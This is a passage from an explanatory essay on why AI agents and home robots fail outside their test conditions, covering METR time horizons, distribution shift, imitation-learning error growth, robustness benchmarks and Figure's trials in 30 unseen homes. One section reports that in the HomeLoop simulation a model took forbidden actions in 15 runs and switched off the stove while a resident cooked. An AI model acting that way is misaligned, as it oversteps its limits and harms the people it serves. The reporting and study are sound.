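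When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents for consistency, the agents often failed at tasks they had already solved, even with the models' deliberate randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Tiny rounding differences and server load can be enough to change what an agent does from one run to the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved slightly, mainly on a simulated customer-service desk and hardly at all on a set of open-ended research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but still be unfit to work alone.

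But an agent's failures are far from independent. METR, a Californian organisation that evaluates AI models, runs each of its test tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, then after one failure a second try has only about a one in six chance of working, because most failures come from tasks that it never solves. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that has done a particular job several times will therefore probably manage it again, though its record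 on that job is little guide to how it will do on a different job of the same length.

### Half the time and four times in five

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes.

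Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to *claude mythos hits 3 hour metr horizon* on Blockchain News, an industry news page. The model's horizon is therefore at least five times shorter when the user needs it to succeed four times in five instead of half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Thomas Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found similar gaps, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

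Compounding explains part of the gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about five hours and the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes.

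The 14-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Other tests partly support the compounding model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined 10,664 agent runs on tasks of different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a curve in which each added stretch of work cuts the success rate by the same proportion, as in *pⁿ*. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain task length, then their performance dropped sharply. Tests on shorter tasks alone would not have revealed this drop.

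People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, human experts succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord's model implies that they would succeed about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also points out that the data mix people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern by itself.

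In 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that AI agents' failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that success rates at different task lengths can't settle this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If some are easy and some nearly impossible, the curve of average success rate against task length flattens at long lengths even when the failure rate within every task is constant. Repeated runs offer a better test. Under a constant failure rate, the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's data it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Zhao suggests that failures may become more likely later in a task, or that the time a task takes humans may be a loose measure of its difficulty. Separating the two explanations would take experiments that vary the length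 of the same task.

The estimates for the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for the Mythos figure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a range of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

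On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. In a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace continued and Ord's original model held, agents would gain one nine of reliability on a task of fixed length about every year. Ord's figure was two years in 2025, when the doubling time was seven months.

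Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour self-contained tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

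## Why performance falls when conditions change

Real work includes situations that benchmarks omit. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix a system encounters in use. The mix affects the failure rate, which is an average over all the situations the system encounters.

Suppose that a share *u* of the situations in use are unfamiliar, meaning unlike anything in the system's training. If the system fails at a rate *f* in familiar situations and at a rate *g* in unfamiliar ones, then

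overall failure rate = (1 − *u*) × *f* + *u* × *g*.

Suppose a robot fails in 0.1% of familiar situations and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 2% of the situations it meets are unfamiliar. Familiar situations add 0.098 percentage points to its overall failure rate, and unfamiliar ones add 0.8. The robot still succeeds 99.1% of the time, but nearly nine in ten of its failures occur in unfamiliar situations.

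| Unfamiliar share of situations | Success rate | Share of failures from unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the maker's laboratory) | 99.9% | none |
| 2% | 99.1% | 89% |
| 10% | 95.9% | 98% |
| 20% | 91.9% | 99% |

Every row describes the same robot, yet its reliability falls from 99.9% in the laboratory to about 90% in the most unfamiliar home. Halving its failure rate in familiar situations would barely change the 99.1% figure, while halving it in unfamiliar ones would raise that figure to 99.5%. The same arithmetic applies to hospital software, such as a widely used sepsis alarm that performed worse in a hospital outside its maker's tests.

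The formula is a simplification. Familiarity is a matter of degree, and a shift can also do harm by making a difficult but familiar situation more common, as when a robot moves to a family that owns a lot of wine glasses.

### Cues that held only in training

Training adjusts a network to use whatever reduces its errors on the training data, including accidents of how people collected the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink was a good cue in the training photographs, but it would be missing when a doctor wanted the network's help in deciding whether a lesion was cancerous. More photographs of the same kind would not have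 solved the problem, because the ink carried information from the doctors' own examinations, and a model would have to use it to get the best possible score.

Robots can pick up similar cues. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. When they deleted the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed almost the same on a group of tasks about handling different objects. When they changed instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in view, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot often carried on with the original task. In training, the model could apparently identify the task from the look of the scene alone.

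OpenVLA-OFT relied on its instructions to some extent, since deleting them hurt it badly on longer tasks. But several models did almost as well after Fei and colleagues added clutter to the table, and much worse after they moved the target object, which suggests that the models had learned the target's location more than its identity. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a separate study of the same benchmark, attributes scores above 90% largely to this kind of memorisation.

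### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Even without a misleading cue, a good model and a bad one may score the same on an ordinary test. A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score equally well on ordinary test data. D'Amour and colleagues showed this by training 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values.

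All 50 copies labelled about 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

They found the same pattern in a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies on pictures from several types of camera, then tested them on a type not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally trustworthy probabilities on every familiar camera, but differed markedly in this respect on the new one. There were only 287 pictures from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did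 not explain the extra variation in accuracy.

In the skin cancer case, the model with the best score was a bad one. When a process is underspecified, a good model may be among those tied for the best score, but the developers can't identify it until they test under changed conditions. The same problem affects software updates. After a maker retrains a robot's policy and gets the same test score, the robot may still behave differently in customers' homes.

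In *Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (2026), two robot policies cleaned a table with a dustpan equally well in the conditions they had trained in. When the researchers changed the overhead camera, one policy succeeded 10% of the time and the other 80%. A buyer who saw only the scores from the training conditions would have had no reason to prefer either. This is not underspecification in the strict sense, because the policies came from different training methods.

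### Situations that never stop appearing

A maker can reduce the unfamiliar share *u* by recording more situations and training on them. How quickly this works depends on how many rare situations there are. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind nobody has recorded yet:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases seen.

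Suppose an engineer sorts the table-clearing robot's log of 1,000 evenings by the oddest thing that happened each evening, such as a cat on the table or a cake with lit candles. If 22 kinds of evening appear exactly once, the chance that tomorrow will be a new kind is about 2.2%. This is because any evening in the log, if it had come last, would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, and that is true of 22 of the 1,000 evenings.

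If there were only 100 kinds of evening, all equally common, the robot would almost certainly have met them all within 1,000 evenings. Homes probably have more kinds than that, some much rarer than others. Suppose the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on without end. The chance that the next evening is of a new kind is then about 2.2% after 1,000 evenings, 0.7% after 10,000 and 0.2% after 100,000. Reducing that chance tenfold takes about a hundred times as many evenings.

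The estimate assumes that future evenings come from the same mix as past ones, so an engineer can't use one family's log to predict how often the robot will meet something new in another family's home. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the evenings. It doesn't show which new situations are dangerous, because an unfamiliar salad bowl and a toddler under the table each count as one new kind.

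### Small errors that carry a robot off course

A robot that learns by imitation can also create unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. In the demonstrations, a person keeps the plate level and the gripper centred. If the robot makes a small mistake, the plate tilts, and the cameras show a scene that appears in no demonstration. The robot's next movement is then more likely to be wrong.

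Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes *T* movements and the policy has a probability *ε* of a mistake at each one, measured in the situations that the person's demonstrations covered. In the worst case, one mistake leads to situations so strange that every later movement is wrong too. There are *T* points at which this can start, each with a probability of at most *ε*, and each start can spoil up to *T* movements. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

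*T* × *ε* × *T* = *T*²*ε*.

For a task of 100 movements with an error rate of 0.1%, the bound on the average number of mistakes is 10. The true worst-case average is about 5, because a mistake halfway through can cause further mistakes only in the second half. If mistakes had no effect on later movements, the average would be 0.1. Doubling the task's length doubles the number of independent mistakes but quadruples the bound.

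This is a worst case, and in many tasks mistakes grow more slowly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task if it is possible to recover from a mistake within a few steps and the policy has a low error rate in the situations it actually reaches, not just in those the human expert reached. To get that low error rate, they had the expert supply the right action in situations the policy had reached, an early form of training on corrections.

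Later theoretical results differ on how serious the problem is without such corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that demonstrations alone can be enough to avoid quadratic growth. The proof requires a suitable training objective, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a policy that uses the same network throughout the task and can match the expert. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, after adjusting for the larger scores that longer tasks allow, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with task length.

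Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such guarantees suit discrete choices, such as the next word in a sentence or a move in a game, better than the movements of a robot arm, which can go any distance in any direction. A program can match a discrete choice exactly, but its copy of a continuous movement is always slightly off. They prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. In one simulation of a system designed to be difficult, doing nothing eventually worked better than every policy that had learned from the expert.

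The result from Simchowitz and colleagues applies to simple policies that map each situation smoothly to one movement. Current robot policies often work differently, outputting several movements at once or choosing at random among plausible ones. Both changes reduced the errors in the simulation. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations also help, because they show the robot what to do when it is slightly off course. But for systems in which disturbances grow by themselves, like a broom balanced on a palm, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors.

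*Where Success Breaks* (2026) reports tests on a physical robot arm in which researchers changed the tablecloth and background, dimmed the light and moved the objects. A policy trained by ordinary imitation learning failed mostly through near misses at the very end of a task, when a plug has to enter its socket and there is little room for error.

### Light, touch and wear

Some causes of failure are physical, such as a change in lighting. *Robust-WAM* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot arm was taught three tasks under white light, including stacking cups and putting a toy carrot on bread, then tested under purple and cyan light with the same camera, scene and objects. An existing policy called GE-Act fell from 80% success to 57% under one colour and 23% under the other. Another policy, FastWAM, fell from 64% to 27% under the first of these colours and 37% under the second, so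 the two policies did worst under different colours. Few homes have purple lighting, but the experiment shows that a change in light alone can cause drops this large.

A camera on the robot's wrist gives some protection against visual changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera in simulation but left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. Ordinary lighting changes cut the success rates of three other models, which had no wrist camera, by 50 to 72 percentage points.

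Other physical causes don't show up in pictures. A wet plate looks much like a dry one but slips more easily, and a robot without touch sensors can't detect this until the plate starts to move. Many depth cameras measure distance from reflected light, so they are unreliable on clear glass, which lets much of the light through. A towel can take so many shapes that a robot may never encounter the same one twice. The robot also changes as its gripper pads wear smooth and its joints loosen, so the same command produces a slightly different movement. Its tested conditions therefore include its own state of repair, and wear can take it outside them even if its surroundings stay the same.

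### Moving the camera, the robot and the objects

To find out which changes matter most, researchers alter one thing at a time in simulation. Fei and colleagues made 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. Each changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects or the quality of the camera image. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark's standard procedure is to train a model only on the ordinary demonstrations and then run each variant once.

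The table gives success rates under six of the seven changes. On unchanged tasks, π0 scored 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.6%. The third column shows OpenVLA-OFT after further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. The last two columns show newer models, MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
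|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

Changes in camera position and starting pose lowered the 2025 models' performance the most. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that, across several benchmarks, robot policies are usually most sensitive to these two factors and less sensitive to lighting and background. This is probably because a new camera angle changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room, while new wallpaper doesn't change which movement is correct.

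Some of these changes are large, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera may move up to twice as far away or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene. A person steering the arm through that camera would also need a moment to adjust. The 21.7% result for starting pose is harder to excuse, because the cameras still show where the arm is.

The varied training raised the score for camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the same software generated both the training and test scenes. Much of the gain probably came from training on camera positions similar to those in the test. The score for changes in starting pose rose by less than nine points.

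Newer models have much better totals. π0.5, a successor to π0, far outscored the older models, and ΔWAM succeeded in 87.8% of all variants, about two points more than π0.5. But ΔWAM did worse than π0 when the layout changed. A total can also hide a serious weakness. The w²VLA model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has about the same total as OpenVLA-OFT but succeeds in only 9.8% of variants with a changed camera.

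All these figures come from changing one thing at a time, whereas moving to a new home changes the light, the layout and the robot's view of the table together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs per pair. If two changes each cut success to 80% of its normal level and their effects are independent, together they should cut it to about 64%. Actual success was consistently lower than this calculation predicts, so even a complete set of one-at-a-time scores would overestimate performance in a new home.

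*Juno* (2026) describes a test of combined changes on a physical robot arm, with 20 runs in each condition. In the training conditions, the Juno policy succeeded every time and a comparison policy succeeded eight times. Juno succeeded 15 times with a new background, 14 times when the height also changed, and 14 times when the object changed as well. The comparison policy failed every run in the changed conditions. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish 14 successes from 15, but the gap between the two policies is too large to be explained by chance.

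### One model in ten further homes

ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the whole home in *HomeLoop*, a simulation in which a vision-language model runs a robot, house cameras and networked devices such as the stove and the water main. In one group of tasks, a smoke alarm goes off, and the cause may be an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. The model has to find the cause and respond correctly, because switching off the stove is right if a pan is overheating but wrong if a resident is cooking dinner.

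The researchers ran most of their experiments in a single-storey house they had designed by hand. They then ran one model, Gemma 4 31B, in ten more homes built from the floor plans of real Swiss flats. They kept only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation could complete. Gemma passed 73 of them, or 42.0%. It would have passed 105, or 60.3%, if it had repeated its result from the first house on every task. In the new homes, it failed 40 times on tasks it had passed in the first house, and passed eight times on tasks it had failed there.

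| Type of task | Combinations tested | Going by the main house | In the ten homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 68 | 70.6% | 47.1% |
| Residents' requests | 60 | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| Visitors and doors | 22 | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Falls | 18 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Chores | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Gemma also made a different kind of mistake in the ten homes. It took forbidden actions in 15 runs, and it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes that included this task. In the standard runs in the main house, it took no forbidden actions, though it often failed to act when it should have. It interrupted the resident's cooking there only in follow-up runs, once when the researchers showed it the cost of each action and once when they withheld the camera images. An engineer who had seen only the standard runs in the main house would have concluded that Gemma was too passive,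 and might have made it quicker to intervene.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The 60.3% depends on a single main-house run of each task, and one lucky run could account for as many as ten of the lost successes. But ElMallah and colleagues had run every task in the main house twice, and Gemma's two results agreed on 19 of the 20 tasks. A stronger objection is that HomeLoop's robot never slips or drops things, and the simulation identifies the objects in view for it. The results therefore measure judgement and planning, and can't replace physical trials such as the one Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, ran in 30 homes.

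Gemma's performance fell in the ten other homes because they contained difficulties that the main house lacked. It had no special training in the main house, so the fall did not come from memorising that house. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six models in the main house, at 61.9%, but nobody has published its results for the other ten.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks *interpolate*, handling new cases that fall among their training examples, but do not reliably *extrapolate* to cases outside them. In an early demonstration, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but gave it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he then gave it an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. In the mixture formula, his claim is that more data can reduce the share of unfamiliar situations, *u*, but will do little to lower the failure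 rate in them, *g*.

In 2025 results, models that scored above 94% on the LIBERO benchmark fell below 25% when the robot arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT kept reaching for the soup when it was instructed to get the sauce. Varied training helped most when it included the same kind of change as the test.

The 2026 results are harder to reconcile with a strict version of this explanation. ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of variants with a changed starting pose, compared with 6.0% for π0. Juno succeeded in 14 of 20 runs with three conditions changed at once, although its developers had not adjusted it for the changes, while another neural network failed all 20. The failure rate of neural networks in unfamiliar situations evidently depends on how developers build and train them.

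Marcus could reply that these models were still interpolating, because their pretraining data may have included similar rooms and camera angles. Outsiders often can't check this, and the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply to images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun pointed out in 2021 that an image consists of so many numbers that a new image almost never lies strictly between old ones, so nearly every use of a network counts as extrapolation in the mathematical sense. Anyone can test a different version of the claim, that when conditions differ from training, performance falls by an amount the ordinary score does not predict. This version has held up. Juno fell from 100% to 70%, and the best overall result on the LIBERO variants still includes about one failure in eight attempts.

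Even a smaller fall in performance may leave a robot too unreliable. If 2% of situations are unfamiliar and a robot never fails in familiar ones, it must succeed in more than 95% of the unfamiliar ones to succeed in more than 99.9% overall. Only two of the 30 success rates in the LIBERO table are above 95%. A robot that fails in 30% of unfamiliar situations, as Juno did in its hardest test, would reach 99.9% overall only if no more than about one situation in 300 were unfamiliar.

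## What home robots achieve in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published the results of 420 trials in *unseen homes*, meaning homes from which a robot had no training data before its test. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots ran on a new model, Helix 2.5, and completed 56% of the chores they attempted.

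### Toys, towels and beds in 30 rented homes

Figure tested its robot on tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Before each trial, people scattered toys over the floor, sofa and tables, left the towels crumpled at any angle, or messed up the bedding. The robot had to use the home's own sofa, bed or folding surface. None of the toys, towels or bedding appeared in the data Figure had used to teach the chores. An AI model searched those data for matches, and people reviewed the result. These details come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean write-up by Park Jung-hwan that reproduces Figure's charts.

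Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other places, using a separate version of the model for each chore. The company used the same three versions in every home and adjusted nothing between visits.

According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules before the trials and ran the evaluation blind. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore within the time limits, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

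| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, at most a minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | Four towels folded and in a basket, at most three minutes each | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place and the duvet smooth, at most a minute per pillow and per side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
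| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Index is a large set of recordings of people's everyday physical activity. Figure's *Introducing Index* explains that the company gathers them through a phone app, having failed to buy data that were good or varied enough. The version without Index had the same design and the same practice at the chores, but its training on them started from random values. (Figure's text gives its success rate as 9%, though the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.)

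The trial follows most of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' recommendations for robot tests, since Figure stated the number of runs, the starting conditions and the criteria for success. But Figure ran the trial itself, and the results have had no independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes, which is about a minute for each of the 237 successful runs. That is too short for folding four towels, so unless Figure sped up the footage, it can show only some of the successful runs.

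The jump from 9% to 56% shows how much better Helix 2.5 does with pretraining on Index than with no pretraining. Every leading developer of household robots now pretrains its models, so this comparison can't show whether Figure is ahead of its rivals.

The counts also leave out how the robots failed. A run counts as one failure whether the robot left one toy under the sofa or someone had to stop it. A forgotten toy hardly matters to a family, so a robot that tidies completely on 40% of evenings and mostly on the others may be well worth having. A robot that someone has to stop is less useful, because somebody has to stay and watch it. None of the chores involved glass, heat or lifting a person, so the results are weak evidence about tasks in which a failure does lasting harm.

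### Failures per toy and per towel

The robot's success rate with single objects is higher than its score for whole chores, because a chore fails if any part of it fails. If a typical run has 14 toys and failures are independent, a robot that finishes 40% of runs must succeed with each toy 93.7% of the time (0.40^(1/14)). For the version without Index, the same calculation gives 80.7%.

The table below repeats this for the other chores, treating each towel, pillow and duvet corner as one item. Index cut failures per item by a factor of about three for toys and just over four for towels and bedding. The last column shows what the result for the whole chore would be if another improvement cut failures per item by the same factor.

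| Chore | Items | Failures per item, without Index | Failures per item, with Index | Whole-chore success after another such gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 14 | 19% | 6% | 74% |
| Towels | 4 | 46% | 11% | 89% |
| Bed | 4 | 42% | 9% | 92% |

Epoch AI suggests that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market, even at around $20,000. On these figures, one more gain of this size would bring the towel and bed tasks to about 90%, and the toy task would need two. Nobody knows how hard it would be to repeat the gain, and the remaining failures may come from rarer situations, which take far more data to cover.

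The calculation is rough. If failures were concentrated in a few runs, the true failure rate per item would be higher than the rate in the table.

If failures were concentrated in certain homes, that would matter even more to a buyer, who has only one home. A 67% success rate at making beds could mean that the robot succeeds two times out of three in every home, which would mildly annoy all buyers. It could also mean that the robot always succeeds in two-thirds of homes and never in the rest, which would make it useless to a third of buyers. Figure's totals are consistent with either, and with fewer than five trials per chore in each home, it would be hard to distinguish the two.

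### Robots that had trained in the home

Figure's trial includes one comparison with the company's previous model, Helix 02, which learned from data collected in the places where it would work. Infobae reports that on one task, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of a Helix 02 policy while using half as much task data and no data from the homes.

Epoch AI says that the Californian company Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 robot model on data from about 104 homes, and that in new homes the model performed almost as well as one trained directly in the test environments. The robot tidied rooms and made beds, although it often needed more than one try.

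If these comparisons hold up, robots now do these particular chores almost as well in an unseen home as in a familiar one. In the mixture formula, the failure rate in unfamiliar situations (*g*) has fallen close to the rate in familiar ones (*f*). This is evidence against the view that neural networks will always do far worse outside their training data. But *f* is still large: the best success rate in Figure's trial was 67%, so the Helix 02 policy, which had trained where it was tested, presumably failed at least about a third of the time. Helix 2.5 might do even better with some data from the home, but the comparison does not test that.

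Varied training data seems to matter a great deal. In one experiment, Physical Intelligence tested how often π0.5 followed instructions in cases that differed from its training data. The full model did so 94% of the time, while a version trained without the data from stationary robots in many other places, including homes, did so only 33% of the time. Following an instruction is less demanding than finishing a chore. The full model also did worse in familiar cases, where it followed 86% of instructions, so the familiar and unfamiliar cases were probably not equally hard.

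### Why delivery robots are in use and kitchen robots are not

Epoch AI's review rates robots on 14 tasks. None of the household tasks in the review has reached even a trial deployment.

| Stage | Household | Industrial | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Cooking simple meals | Assembling IKEA furniture | |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish | Connecting cables in a computer, inserting keys and other small objects | |
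| Works in the laboratory | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | Sorting packages | |
| Trial deployment | | | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Commercial use | | Picking warehouse goods | Working underwater |

Navigation is ahead because it forgives small errors. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without anyone noticing, but a gripper that is ten centimetres off misses the glass or knocks it over. A robot that is only travelling also has no need to control how hard it presses on things, and what it learns in simulation carries over better to the real world. When it gets confused, it can usually stop. (Stopping is not always harmless, since delivery robots on wheels occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road.)

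The success of these machines is limited evidence that robots can work in unfamiliar places. Delivery robots work in small zones of a few cities, and most robots that carry people or goods inside buildings work in places already mapped. Epoch AI found little testing of whether these indoor robots could work in a new building. These machines are in use partly because their tasks leave room for error and partly because their makers chose the conditions.

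The same is true of the most reliable folding robots. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. In three months of commercial work, the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients, and 99% met the quality standard. By the rough estimate above, Figure's robots failed with about 11% of towels in the 30 homes. The standards and the robots differ, so the surroundings may not explain the whole gap. But DYNA's robots fold similar towels repeatedly, while Figure's had to fold unfamiliar towels on unfamiliar tables and then put them in a basket.

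Figure's robots have also worked in places that were better prepared for them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites BMW's account of a ten-month pilot in South Carolina, in which an earlier Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage, which a family could not reasonably be expected to do at home.

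Laundry and tidying are the household tasks closest to practical use, and the best evidence on them in Epoch AI's review comes from Physical Intelligence. Its robots fold T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

Kitchens remain harder, even though several robots can do parts of the work. Figure's robot loads plates, bowls and glasses into a dishwasher and starts it, but leaves the cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robots wipe surfaces, put things away and scrub a greasy pan. No robot has done the whole job. Epoch AI suspects that a new kitchen may be easier for robots to handle than changes in a familiar one, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it. Developers have not tested these variations, although they are common.

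A home robot's speed matters less than its reliability. Household robots take two to ten times as long as a person, but a robot that needs half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner time if the owner can leave it unattended.

### What demonstration videos leave out

Most public evidence about home robots consists of short videos made by the companies that sell them. These videos can leave out failed attempts and much else.

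Robot videos often don't show what people did beforehand or off camera. In videos of Zippy, a pair of robot arms that cook meat, somebody has already peeled and cut the ingredients. A robot at Berkeley helps to assemble a shelf, but a person does all the screwing, and the last plank has special handles for the robot to hold. In a video of 1X's home robot NEO watering plants, the robot does not appear to be working by itself. 1X has told buyers that they will be able to book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar chores. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that people had to take control in many unusual cases.

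Sped-up video can hide how slowly a robot works. Epoch AI found demonstrations of bedroom tidying that played at up to ten times their real speed. Slowness matters little for a chore done while the owner is out, but it would matter a lot for a robot that helps somebody into bed.

Whether a robot could do the same task elsewhere is the hardest thing to judge from a video. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with keys. Epoch AI noticed that the robot oriented each key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a four-minute run with a dishwasher, which the company believes was the longest and most complex task a humanoid robot had completed by itself. The achievement was real, but the robot's training data came from the place where it worked, so the run was no evidence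 of how it would perform in other kitchens. Epoch AI assumes that a skill does not transfer unless the developer has shown that it does.

Longer, unedited videos are much better evidence. Figure released an uncut hour of a robot sorting packages on a conveyor belt and claimed 95% accuracy. Viewers could see the robot struggle and recover, and could time it. Epoch AI estimated that it was about four times slower than an average worker. But the video showed only one robot at one belt with a few types of package, so it doesn't show how the robot would handle other packages.

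Some short videos unintentionally show robots' mistakes. In one filmed by a company called MindOn, a humanoid robot watering plants poured water on the leaves and the floor.

### Simulated homes

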